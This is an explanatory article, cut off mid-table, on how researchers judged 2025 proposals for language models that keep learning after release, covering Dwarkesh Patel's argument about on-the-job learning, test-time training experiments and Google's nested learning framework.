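# How leading researchers judged the 2025 proposals for AI models that keep learning after release

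## The argument that AI cannot learn on the job, and what would answer it

Continual learning is the ability to gain lasting new knowledge and skills during use without losing old ones. People do this routinely, and employers rely on it when they pay a new hire for months before the work is worth the wage. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, mostly cannot do it. In 2025, four lines of research proposed ways around this by letting a model change itself while in use. They appeared during a dispute about timelines, or forecasts of when AI will be able to do most human work. That June, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, had given the lack of continual learning as his main reason for expecting a longer wait than many of his guests did. What the proposals would have to achieve depends on how a model learns and why it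 stops learning.

### How a model learns, and when it stops

Patel uses the example of an AI video editor working for a small channel. The editor's abilities come from its weights, the numbers inside the model that govern how strongly each unit influences the next. The weights start out random, and during training the developer's software adjusts them a little at a time, over a vast quantity of data, until the model responds usefully. The adjusting ends when the developer releases the model, so an editor that starts work on Monday will still have the same weights in six months.

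Some products seem to remember their users, so people often don't realize that the model isn't learning from them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from early 2026, describes how these products keep notes about the user in a separate database, which the model reads as it would an attached file. Praise in a chat session does not change the weights. Keeping the weights fixed has advantages, because if every user's feedback changed them, hostile users could teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning ones would gradually erode its original training.

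The editor can still adapt within a session. If it is told in the morning that the channel never uses jump cuts, it will be leaving them out by the afternoon. This is called in-context learning, in which the model adapts to the text of the current session while its weights stay fixed. It is fast, but the lesson is lost when the session ends unless somebody saves it as a note. The model can also take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and by early 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens.

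To change the editor permanently, its owner would have to fine-tune it, which means training the already trained model further on new data, perhaps a few years of rough cuts paired with the versions that went out. A cheaper form of fine-tuning is the LoRA adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights added to a frozen model. An adapter takes up about as much memory as a short iPhone video and works well for small adjustments, but it is poorly suited to large ones. Transformer likens adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook, and it would take an unwieldy number of them to turn the cookbook into a motorcycle repair manual.

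Fine-tuning also causes a problem that has troubled researchers for more than 35 years. A network stores what it knows across all its weights, so training on new data changes those weights and can erase old abilities. An AI editor trained heavily on one channel's style might get worse at subtitles. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and the usual remedy is to mix old data in with the new. The problem persists when a model gets small, frequent updates for one firm, which is the setting that matters here. According to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese report on a conversation that Patel hosted in September 2026, Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten, said that two common ways of updating a model both cause catastrophic forgetting after hundreds of small updates. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and a reward strengthens what worked, did better at keeping old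 abilities because it barely changes the weights, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge.

Sample efficiency is how much a learner improves from each example or experience. A human editor may change a habit after one remark from the boss. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens between birth and adulthood, while developers train a leading model on tens to hundreds of trillions. The model's total is at least fifty thousand times larger, and about a million times larger towards the top of the range. This gap applies to training. Within a session, the same models can learn from very little, as the jump-cut example suggests, but what they learn there does not last. Much of the difficulty of continual learning comes from this mismatch, because lasting learning needs far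 more data than one channel produces.

### Patel's essay of June 2025

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) explained why he disagreed with podcast guests who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was two years away. He points out that he is not an AI researcher, and his evidence was mostly his own experience. He had spent probably more than a hundred hours building small tools on top of language models to help produce his show (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He wanted the models to rewrite automatic transcripts so that they read well, pick out clips worth posting, and sometimes write an essay with him passage by passage. He rated them "5/10" at these tasks, which should suit a language model better than almost any others because they are short, self-contained, and have language as both input and output.

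Patel complained that the model's work scored five out of ten, which is decent for a first week, but stayed at that level. He could rework the standing instructions, but he could not give the model the general feedback that an employee absorbs and acts on. His human editors had become extremely good without a special training programme for each part of the job. They had noticed small things and thought about what the audience liked and what excited Patel. He argued that this kind of learning, more than raw intelligence, makes people useful at work.

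Patel illustrated the point with saxophone lessons. A child learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. In his hypothetical, the teacher instead sends each student away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to the next student, who has never touched a saxophone and must play Charlie Parker from them. When that student fails too, the teacher improves the notes. Patel argued that no set of notes will ever be good enough, yet writing notes is the only way users can teach a language model.

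Patel granted that models improve within a session. When he and a model wrote an essay together, its first suggestions were bad, but after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result, its next suggestions were good. The model lost that understanding when the session ended. He did not think summaries would solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, summarises a long session so that work can continue, and Patel had seen it undo an optimisation that he and the model had worked hard on because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected worse results in other fields, because nearly everything in software is already text.

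Several conclusions followed. If AI progress stopped that day, he thought, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on the podcast that even with progress stalled, white-collar work should be automated within about five years. Patel then gave two dates at which he would take an even bet:

- **2028** for an AI that does a small business's taxes from end to end, as well as a competent general manager could in a week, including chasing receipts across websites and emailing people for missing invoices.
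- **2032** for an AI that learns on the job as easily and quickly as a human, in any white-collar work. His test was the video editor: after six months it should understand his preferences, the channel and the audience as deeply as a person would.

Only the 2032 date is a forecast about continual learning. The date for AI doing taxes is about computer use, where Patel saw other obstacles, such as the shortage of recorded examples to train on and the hours a model must work before anyone can tell whether it succeeded. He was also unsure of both dates. He noted that seven years is a long time, about as long as had passed since the first GPT model, and he called superintelligence by 2028 entirely plausible.

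Patel also expected companies to release a "broken early version" of continual learning well before anything that learned like a person, because they have reason to release improvements quickly. He did not expect a company to announce one day that it had solved the problem. Though pessimistic about the next few years, the essay is very optimistic about the decades after. Patel expected AI that learned like a person to change the world fast once it arrived, since copies of one model working in thousands of jobs could pool what they learned, which human employees cannot do.

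Patel has since changed his general forecast and now expects superintelligence by 2030, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). He has not taken back the example. In late November, he remarked in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, "but it can't be my video editor".

### Five premises, and where the answers land

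Patel did not number his steps. Laid out as an argument for the claim that AI will not soon replace most workers, they come to five:

1. Most jobs need learning on the job.
2. Released models do not retain what they learn.
3. Notes and long contexts cannot replace that kind of learning.
4. There is no obvious way to add online learning, meaning learning that goes on during use, to these models.
5. Finding one will take years.

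Premises 1 to 3 together imply that today's kind of model cannot do most jobs, and premises 4 and 5 add that this will last. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of the five. Someone who denies premise 1 or 3 thinks that frozen models could take over much of the work as they are, or with better tools around them. Someone who denies premise 4 or 5 may agree with Patel about everything that frozen models lack but expect models to gain it soon. If that happens, Patel's reasoning about pooled experience leads to very rapid change.

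Critics immediately objected to **Premise 1**. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Patel was simply wrong to think that models stuck at the 2025 level would fail to transform the economy. He argued that businesses would build their work around what the models can do, whereas Patel pictured models failing to fit into roles designed for human employees. He added that most hours of white-collar work are much less bespoke than producing Patel's show. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a narrower objection in a comment under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay. He agreed that learning on the job is very useful, and he also doubted that mass automation would come without further progress. But he thought something else was holding the models back on most useful tasks. In software, he said, they could not yet match a human given three hours, usually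 because they were confused or bad at acting on their own.

Greenblatt's version was fair in June 2025 but has weakened with time. As models get less confused and work for longer stretches, it becomes more likely that their remaining failures come from an inability to learn. A system that solves famous problems in mathematics but still cannot edit one person's videos fits Patel's account fairly well. Mowshowitz's objection does not weaken in the same way, because it depends on how far firms will reorganise themselves, which no result in machine learning can settle. Patel has conceded some ground to it. In his 2026 essay on data, he accepts that developers can train models directly on tasks that are common enough, and that jobs differ in how much unfamiliar thinking they demand.

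Hardly anyone disputes **Premise 2**, which mostly describes how companies release models, though there are minor exceptions. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, says it trains its Composer model on real interactions with users and produces a new version as often as every five hours. An older Cursor model that suggests edits learns from more than 400 million requests a day, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, published in June 2026. But that model learns only which suggestions users accept, and it learns this for everybody at once. Patel knew of no model that learned different things for different users. The video editor needs to learn that way, because what it learns about one channel may be false of the next.

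**Premise 3** relies on the saxophone analogy. People who think context is enough reject the premise because they doubt the weights would need to change if a context window could hold six months of work. In thezvi's reply, Mowshowitz attacked the analogy itself. He pointed out that the notes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, that the teacher can rewind time and send in the same student as often as he likes, and that the student can have tools. In response to Patel's complaint that a model grasps his style and then loses it, he suggested starting each session with well-chosen earlier examples. On the other side, Dan Biderman of Engram, which works on memory for models, grants in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that notes are valuable and that nobody should discard them, but he observes that people also return to work the next morning with some new intuition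 about where to look, which they never wrote down.

The saxophone is probably a poor example for settling this, because playing one is a bodily skill, and no one expects to acquire those by reading. Video editing falls between bodily skills and those that can be learned by reading. "No jump cuts" fits in a note, but a sense of when a pause has become funny may not, or may take a hundred examples to convey. How much of a typical job depends on judgment that is hard to write down is an empirical question, and in 2025 neither Patel nor Mowshowitz had measured it.

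**Premise 4** is the target of the four research proposals, each of which is a candidate for the method that Patel could not see:

- *Test-time training* updates some of a model's weights by gradient steps, small corrections that reduce its error, on the very input it is working on.
- *Nested learning*, a framework from Google, has parts of a model update at different speeds, so that some can take in yesterday's edit while others hold steady.
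- A *memory layer* is a large table of trainable entries inside a model. Each input uses only a few of them, which gives new facts somewhere to go without disturbing everything else.
- *Self-editing* has the model write the training data or instructions used to update its own weights.

A second objection to the premise is that a method for learning on the job already exists. Patel had considered reinforcement learning and found it too unlike human learning. He allowed that a model might set itself practice problems based on his feedback, but he thought that sounded "really hard" and doubted it would work for all kinds of work. Greenblatt, replying under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, guessed that people learn on the job much as reinforcement learning does, by noticing that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjusting. Models judge their own work less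 reliably and learn less from each correction, but he argued that both were differences of degree and were shrinking. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, if somebody offered it as an easy product. Mowshowitz likewise thought LoRA adapters could handle the sort of preferences those tasks involved.

If they are right, premise 4 relies too heavily on the word "obvious", since a method can be obvious and still be too inefficient to help. Patel came close to saying so a year later, writing in the June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay that architecture did not seem to be "fundamentally the bottleneck". Several of the 2025 proposals are changes of architecture, but a new place to store what the editor learns is of limited use if the editor needs ten thousand corrections to learn it.

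Patel used history to support **premise 5**, which is a forecast. He argued that training a model to solve checkable problems in mathematics and code looks simple in hindsight, but two years passed between the launch of GPT-4 and the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He offered this as a reason for patience about computer use, but it applies at least as well to continual learning. Mowshowitz read the same history differently, estimating that it took about four months to go from a known working idea to full implementation. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, suspected in a comment Mowshowitz quotes that the inability to learn on the job was the kind of limitation that lasts until somebody finds a "magic trick". Others, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected AI to speed up the search for a solution.

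The four proposals bear on premise 5 only indirectly. A method that works in a small model shortens the wait if only engineering remains, but hardly shortens it if the method fails at scale or solves the easier half of the problem. The proposals are also weaker evidence against Patel than they might seem, because he had predicted partial solutions in the form of broken products, and a research paper is less than that. People with short timelines and people with long ones both expected such papers in 2025. How quickly the papers lead to something an employer would notice could separate the two camps. Restating his argument that December, Patel wrote that if models will soon learn on the job, there is little point in companies drilling them in Excel and web browsing beforehand, and if they will not, AGI is not imminent (Dwarkesh, 2025).

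### What counts as an answer, and whose verdict it is

Researchers who discuss the proposals often misunderstand one another because "progress on continual learning" can mean many things. Three grades of progress are enough to distinguish these meanings, and the video editor example can serve as the test for each.

A proposal is *incremental* if it improves on something existing methods already do in part. For example, the editor might forget a little less when its owner fine-tunes it, or handle somewhat longer footage. Such a proposal does not cast doubt on premise 4. A proposal is *promising* if it shows a lasting gain from use that frozen weights with notes would not have given, even if only in a small model or on an artificial task, and if nothing known rules out the same gain in a large model doing real work. This puts premise 4 in doubt and leaves premise 5 open. A proposal is *sufficient*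 if, added to models of the current kind, it would meet Patel's 2032 standard: after six months the editor has learned as much about the channel as a human hire would, it has kept its old skills, and the same method works in other white-collar jobs. A proposal could fall well short of this standard and still be worth a great deal of money.

Researchers differed in what they were judging as well as in how favorably they judged it. Some were judging a specific proposal. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that nested learning was "not a breakthrough" and probably made the model forget only a little less. In the terms above, he was calling it incremental.

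Many of the most quoted statements are about continual learning in general and don't mention a specific proposal. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning "is not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, suggested that it could prove hard. When asked in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) for the likeliest technical reason that superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036, he included a failure to solve continual learning. These remarks don't show what any of the three thinks of memory layers or self-editing. Amodei may have had unpublished work at Anthropic in mind, or only the general trend.

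Researchers know their own work best but also have the most reason to like it, so their judgments of it are most informative when they go against their own interest. An investor asked Ali Behrouz, the lead author of the nested learning paper, how far his results went towards continual learning. He said that what he had presented might be enough, "but I doubt that," according to Transformer.

A researcher's silence about a proposal is none of these kinds of judgment, and we cannot infer one from the researcher's general optimism or pessimism. For example, when Patel predicted in June 2025 that a broken version of continual learning would come first, he used the phrase "test time training" only as another name for continual learning. His Dwarkesh Podcast essay gives no verdict on the research that goes by that name, although the phrase can read like one.

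## Test-time training: updating weights while the model works

Researchers use "test-time training" more narrowly than Patel did, to mean only gradient steps taken on the input the model is processing. A gradient measures how the model's error would change if each weight moved slightly, and a gradient step moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error. Ordinary training consists of many such steps before release, and test-time training adds more afterwards. An AI video editor that reads a long transcript would therefore finish with slightly different weights than it started with.

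In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to statistical methods of the 1970s, which fitted a new model around each new case, and to a later technique called dynamic evaluation, which kept training a language model on the text it was reading. They argue that a frozen model must use its limited capacity to prepare for every input it might meet, which limits how good it can be at any one of them. Only one of those inputs will actually arrive, so they suggest training the model on it when it does.

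### One update by hand

A gradient step needs an error to reduce, and nobody marks the model's work while it is in use. Text gets around this because it contains its own answers. The model predicts the next token, looks at the token that really comes next, and computes a loss, which is large if it gave that token a low probability. Then it applies the update rule:

*new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss*

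The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a model that predicts a number by multiplying its input by a single weight. Suppose the weight starts at 0.5, the step size is 0.05, and the first example in the text pairs the input 2 with the answer 3.

1. The model predicts 0.5 × 2 = 1.
2. The loss, here the squared error, is (1 − 3)² = 4.
3. The gradient is 2 × (1 − 3) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that a larger weight would lower the loss.
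4. The new weight is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9.
5. The next input is 3, and its answer is 4.5. The new weight predicts 2.7, where the old one would have predicted 1.5, so the squared error is 3.24 instead of 9.

The second prediction improved because both examples follow the same rule (multiply by 1.5). If the second example had followed a different rule, the update could have made its prediction worse.

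These steps form the inner loop. Many recent versions add an outer loop, which runs before release and prepares the model for being updated. Ordinary training would adjust the starting weight of 0.5 to reduce its error on the second example before the inner step, which is 9. The outer loop instead adjusts the starting weight to reduce the error that remains after the inner step (3.24 in this example), averaged over many training texts. This is slow because it requires taking the gradient of a calculation that already contains a gradient.

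In a toy experiment, Tandon and colleagues removed a model's ability to look back at earlier tokens, so the updates were its only memory. The updates helped only slightly without the outer loop, but the model predicted text almost as well as one that could look back at every earlier token when the outer loop had prepared it for the updates.

### Training on a single puzzle

In one use of the method, the model trains on a few solved examples of an unfamiliar task before attempting the next example. The best-known experiment is by Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. They used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle illustrates a hidden rule with two to seven pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

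Each puzzle had only a handful of example pairs, so the researchers used them to make more training data. They held back each pair in turn as a practice question and used the others as its worked examples. They also shuffled the examples and flipped, rotated and recoloured the grids, which leaves the underlying logic intact. This gave up to 250 practice questions per puzzle. The model took a small number of gradient steps on these questions, updating only a LoRA adapter made for that puzzle. It then answered several transformed versions of the real question, and a vote among the answers picked its two final attempts.

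Test-time training raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights on the 400 public evaluation puzzles from 18.3% to 47.1%. A stronger starting model reached 53.0%, and combining it with a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles brought the score to about 62%, slightly above the human average of 60.2%. The combined system scored only 47.5% on a hidden set of puzzles. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 mostly verbal tasks, training on ten examples per task raised an 8-billion-weight model's score from 50.5% to 57.8%. Matching brackets and ordering adjectives were among the tasks that improved most, while results got worse on evaluating logical expressions, which has to be done step by step.

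These gains are in exactly correct answers, so the model did more than predict text a little better. For the length of one puzzle, it had something that deserves to be called a skill. But it had a lot of help. The researchers had first fine-tuned it on synthetic puzzles of the same general kind, and without the flips and recolourings it lost more than half of its solutions in a smaller test. Nobody knows how to make equivalent changes to a rough cut of a podcast so that it still teaches the same lesson. High scores on these puzzles also don't require updating the weights. The same comparison lists OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length with its weights frozen, at 82.8%. Researchers continue to study the method on these puzzles, most recently in *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026).

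Related work has shown larger gains where a computer can check the answers. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier variants of each problem and used reinforcement learning on them before returning to the original. TTT-Discover, described in the overview *Three Levels of TTT*, applies reinforcement learning to a single open problem in fields such as mathematics and chip software. These methods would be hard to apply to an editor, because its owner cannot score thousands of attempts at the same cut.

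### Compressing a long text into weights

The other main use of test-time training is processing long documents. The model stores what it has read in its fast weights, which are weights that change as it reads. This addresses a problem with the standard design, called full attention, in which the model uses every earlier token each time it produces a new one, so each new token takes more computation as the text grows. Designs that need less computation use only a recent stretch of text and lose the rest.

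Tandon and colleagues' model, TTT-E2E, uses a window of about 8,000 tokens and relies on its weights for everything earlier. About every thousand tokens, it takes one gradient step, which changes only one type of layer in the last quarter of the network. Each block that changes also has a second layer that stays frozen, to protect what the model learned before release. The researchers built models with 125 million to 3 billion weights and tested them on book passages of up to 128,000 tokens.

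At 3 billion weights, TTT-E2E predicted text slightly better than full attention at every length tested, while other efficient designs fell behind as texts got longer. It also read the longest texts 2.7 times faster than full attention. In a comparison at 8,000 tokens with a 760-million-weight model, the loss fell from 2.827 to 2.805, which makes the correct next token only about 2% more probable. Training was 3.4 times slower than normal on short texts, where developers usually use most of their compute, although the researchers suggest that starting from an existing model could avoid most of the slowdown.

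Much of the advantage over full attention did not come from learning during use. It was largest early in a text and was already present before the first gradient step. Tandon and colleagues explain that a model that will be updated as it reads can start with weights suited to the present passage, because updates will adapt them to later passages. This is a sensible use of the model's capacity.

The researchers got a clearer picture of what the weights had retained by hiding an irrelevant string in a long passage and asking for it back. The table shows the success rate on the easiest version of this test. The last row is the calculated share of the passage that fits in the 8,000-token window.

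| Length of passage (tokens) | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Window only, no updates | 100 | 50 | 26 | 13 | 7 |
| TTT-E2E | 100 | 46 | 24 | 13 | 6 |
| Share of passage in window | 100 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6 |

TTT-E2E seems to find the string when it is still in the context window and almost never otherwise, so the updates did not help with this kind of recall. The researchers regard this as a drawback of compression, which discards details that look irrelevant, and they point out that people also forget the exact words of a lecture while keeping the intuition. The comparison is reasonable, but an editor also has to remember some arbitrary details, such as the spelling of a sponsor's name, and the weights would probably lose them.

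Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), from ByteDance and Peking University, avoided this weakness in *In-Place Test-Time Training* by keeping the model's attention unchanged and adding weight updates alongside it. Their method also works on existing models, because it uses one of the matrices in each ordinary block as the fast weights and needs no new kind of layer. Several earlier designs had trained fast weights to reproduce the token being read, but Feng and colleagues trained them to predict the tokens that follow it. If a transcript says early on that the guest's dog is called Biscuit, this update should make "Biscuit" more likely the next time the dog comes up. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that their update raises the score of the right continuation and barely changes the others, whereas learning to reproduce the current token barely raises the right continuation's score.

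They tested the method on RULER, a set of long-text exercises that includes finding hidden strings. They gave a 4-billion-weight Qwen model about 35 billion tokens of further training, once with the updates and once without. With the updates, it scored 78.7 rather than 74.3 at 64,000 tokens and 77.0 rather than 74.8 at 128,000, but half a point lower at 4,000. Models with 8 and 14 billion weights gained between two and three points at 64,000 tokens, and the updates added negligible overhead to running the models.

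By the grades set out earlier, both long-text methods are incremental, since they help a model handle somewhat longer texts. They may support the case against Patel's third premise, that long contexts cannot replace learning on the job, more than the case against his fourth, because they make long contexts work better or take less computation. But if a person takes in about 200 million tokens before adulthood, as Patel estimates, then six months of experience comes to five or six million, more than forty times the longest text that Tandon and colleagues tried. The number of fast weights also stays fixed as the text gets longer. When the researchers let only three of 24 layers change, the model stopped keeping up with full attention on long texts. They settled on six layers, and expect that much longer texts might need more.

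### What happens when the session ends

In all three experiments, the weight changes are temporary. Akyürek and colleagues make a new adapter for each puzzle. Tandon and colleagues start each new text from the same prepared weights. Feng and colleagues reset the fast weights at the end of each document so that it doesn't affect the next one. An AI editor built in any of these ways would not retain what it learned from one day to the next, which was Patel's complaint.

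Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reach the same conclusion about the field as a whole in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving systems. They rank methods used after release by how long the improvement lasts. Revising an answer helps only with the current task, test-time updates last for a session, and changes to an agent's tools and saved skills can accumulate indefinitely. But they also mention newer variants that save lessons in small lasting memories, or that have a periodic "sleep" phase to move what the model learned in a session into lasting weights.

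The update rule does not require a reset. Tandon and colleagues note that people "do not constantly reset their minds" and cite a robotics study in which a system that kept its updates improved much more than one that discarded them. But that robot watched one continuous video stream from one workstation, and lessons from different tasks can interfere with each other. When Akyürek and colleagues trained a single shared adapter on all their ARC puzzles, the model solved seven fewer, a drop of 24%. Sharing an adapter helped on BIG-Bench Hard. Their explanation is that the verbal tasks come with instructions that tell them apart and often teach related things, while the ARC puzzles all look alike and produce conflicting updates. An editor that worked for one channel might therefore be able to keep its updates, but the lessons could interfere if it served a hundred channels from the same weights.

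If the updates became permanent, the model would also need a signal for which text to imitate. The loss in the long-text methods rewards predicting whatever text is there, so predicting a bad cut counts as much as predicting the owner's complaint about it. TTT-E2E also keeps updating on its own output once it has written enough of it.

### Lower loss without recall

*Beyond Perplexity* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the most direct examination of the method so far, addresses whether a model would know what it had been told if the updates did last. Many papers on test-time training report perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, calculated from the loss, as their main result. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University and MBZUAI in Abu Dhabi, accept that lower perplexity is good evidence that a model has adapted to the text in front of it, but they object when people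 cite it as evidence that a model can remember a user. They call this "evidence migration" and add that many of the original papers make no such claim.

They sort evidence into three levels:

- **S-level** evidence shows that a model adapts to a stream of text, a subject area or a task.
- **B-level** evidence shows that information has been stored or compressed inside the model in some form.
- **D-level** evidence shows that something a user mentioned once changes the model's later behaviour, after the original message is gone and under tests such as rewording, delay or contradiction.

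Song and colleagues' audit covered 24 papers available by April 2026. Six introduce tests of assistants' memory, and the other 18 present methods, none of which they rated D-level. They rated In-Place Test-Time Training S-level. They rated TTT-E2E S-level in their main discussion but B-level in their detailed listing, where they call it a borderline case and say the choice does not affect the conclusion. One person did all the rating, so the individual grades deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

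In an experiment, they also told Qwen models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights a made-up fact, such as the access code for an invented archive, and took one gradient step on that sentence using a LoRA adapter. They then removed the sentence and asked for the code, sometimes directly, sometimes in other words, and sometimes after a delay. The update reduced the loss, the usual measure of success, on both the sentence and the correct answer, but none of the three models produced a correct code in any of the 48 trials of each kind. In a typical case, the improvement was equivalent to raising the right answer's probability from about 0.5% to 0.9%, and the model still answered "1234567890".

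More steps did produce recall, at a price. These are the results for the smallest model, with the last column showing how often it still answered unrelated questions properly:

| Gradient steps | Recalled, asked directly | Recalled, reworded | Unrelated answers intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 141 of 144 |
| 4 | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 | 135 of 144 |
| 16 | 35 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 14 of 144 |

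After sixteen steps, the model had learned most of the codes but lost nearly everything else the researchers checked, a case of catastrophic forgetting caused by a single sentence. The models learned corrections no better than new facts. When given a code and then a corrected one, the models updated by one step failed to produce either code in all 72 cases. On small sets of user preferences and procedures, which are closer to what an editor has to learn, the smallest model again lowered its loss but got none of 24 right.

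Notes did much better. The smallest model answered all 48 questions when a simple keyword search retrieved the right sentence for it. When Song and colleagues reworded the saved sentences and added decoys, the search ranked a decoy first every time, although the right sentence was nearly always among the top three. They conclude that anyone who claims test-time training gives a model memory should compare it with notes, using the same information and the same budget. Test-time training would not have to win every comparison, because storing information in weights might still be useful when privacy or speed matters. But a fact spread through the weights is harder to find or remove than a note, which an owner can read and delete.

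The experiment's scores of zero are weaker evidence against TTT-E2E and In-Place Test-Time Training than they appear, because Song and colleagues tested neither method. They used one family of models and one simple kind of update, with no outer loop to prepare the model for it. In Tandon and colleagues' toy experiment, updates worked with that preparation but barely helped without it. A prepared model might absorb an access code in one step, although the hidden-string results for TTT-E2E are a reason to doubt it. Nobody has published the test that would settle this, which is to tell such a model something once, keep the updated weights, and ask about it a week later.

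### Who has judged the method

Feng and colleagues call their work "a promising step" towards continual learning. Tandon and colleagues go further and describe reading a long text as itself a continual-learning problem. They argue that test-time training captures two features of human learning that conventional continual-learning research neglects: each person learns from their own life, and people do not stop working to train. Both points fit the video editor well, but neither paper reports a model that retained anything from one document to the next.

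Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin, who co-wrote the TTT-E2E paper, launched a company called Noeri on 16 November 2026 with $110 million, according to Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*. Noeri's announcement makes a stronger claim than the paper, crediting their research on test-time training with showing that a model that keeps learning after release can gain abilities it lacked before and make discoveries. The mention of discoveries fits TTT-Discover, which they also co-wrote, better than it fits the work on long texts. *The plural of intelligence*, on Noeri's website, promises customers that "every task, failure and correction becomes a lesson", which would be a D-level claim in Song and colleagues' terms. The site also lists skills and tools among the things its AI refines, so the improvement need not come from updated weights.

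Few outsiders have judged test-time training by name. Song and colleagues find that the evidence does not yet support claims of memory, but they say stronger versions may pass their tests. Chen and colleagues judge how long the updates last. The journalist Timothy B. Lee only asked, in the subtitle of *LLMs are much worse than humans at learning from experience* in December 2024, whether the method could supply the missing ability to learn from experience. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted Noeri's announcement in his newsletter. In *Import AI 482*, he discusses what such companies could mean for the balance of power in AI but does not say whether he thinks the technique works. Amodei, Douglas and Millidge do not mention test-time training in their general predictions.

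## Nested learning: parts of a model that learn at different speeds

Test-time training usually lets some of a model's weights change as it reads and leaves the rest frozen. Nested learning, a framework that Google researchers announced in November 2025, adds weights that change at speeds in between. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare today's models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who remember the distant past and the last few minutes but cannot form new long-term memories. A standard model's attention takes in each new token immediately, but its feed-forward blocks, which store what it learned in training, never change after release. The researchers replace each of these blocks with a chain of blocks that update at different speeds.

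### Three speeds over 1,000 steps

A block that updates every 100 steps keeps its weights fixed for 99 steps, then applies the sum of the corrections from all 100. The table shows three blocks over 1,000 steps. Its last column assumes that steps 901 to 950 come from an unusual project, such as a comedy special that an AI video editor has to edit between its normal interviews.

| Block | Updates every | Updates in 1,000 steps | Updates during the comedy special |
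|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 step | 1,000 | 50 |
| Medium | 10 steps | 100 | 5 |
| Slow | 100 steps | 10 | 0 |

At step 950, the fast block has adjusted to comedy 50 times and may have become somewhat worse at handling interviews. The slow block still has the weights it had before the project began. Every input passes through all three blocks, so the older knowledge remains available, and Behrouz and colleagues argue that further training can restore it to the fast block.

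Some of this protection only delays the change. At step 1,000 the slow block applies a hundred corrections together, fifty of them from the comedy special. If all the blocks use the same small step size, the slow one ends up roughly as far from its old weights as if it had applied the corrections one by one. How long old knowledge survives therefore depends on the step sizes as well as the update schedule. Nathan Labenz raised a similar point when he interviewed Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, for *Nested Learning*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution released in June 2026. Behrouz said he had not studied how the step size affects each block. As far as he remembered, the team had used intervals of 128, 512 and 2,048 tokens, which they chose by intuition. At those intervals, the blocks would update 1,024, 256 and 64 times over a text of 131,072 tokens.

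### From Titans to Hope

The researchers' demonstration model, Hope, extends an earlier Google design called Titans. As Transformer describes it, Titans runs a small memory module beside a frozen core, and the module changes its own weights when it receives surprising input. The gradient measures the surprise, so a badly wrong prediction causes a large change. In Titans, the weights that control what the module stores, how much it changes at each update and how quickly it forgets are fixed after training. Hope also updates most of those weights as it reads, so its designers call it self-modifying.

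Hope then passes the result through the chain of blocks that learn at different speeds. The self-modifying memory learns in a more sophisticated way than these blocks but stores less. A second version, Hope-Attention, keeps ordinary attention and adds only the chain. The researchers can also convert an existing model by having its feed-forward blocks update at different rates.

Hope's chain of parts that learn at different speeds is meant to prevent forgetting. It contributes less than Hope's other half to accuracy on ordinary language tasks, which do not measure forgetting. When the researchers removed the chain, average accuracy fell from 58.1% to 57.3%. When they kept the chain but froze the weights that produce the content to be stored, it fell to 55.1%.

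### What the researchers tested

Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope from scratch at two sizes, 760 million weights on 30 billion tokens and 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, and compared it with ten other designs. The table gives two sets of results for the larger size because the shorter version they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has different figures from the full paper of December 2025. Lower perplexity is better, and accuracy is the average over eight tests of language and common sense.

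| Design | Perplexity, conference | Perplexity, full paper | Accuracy, conference | Accuracy, full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
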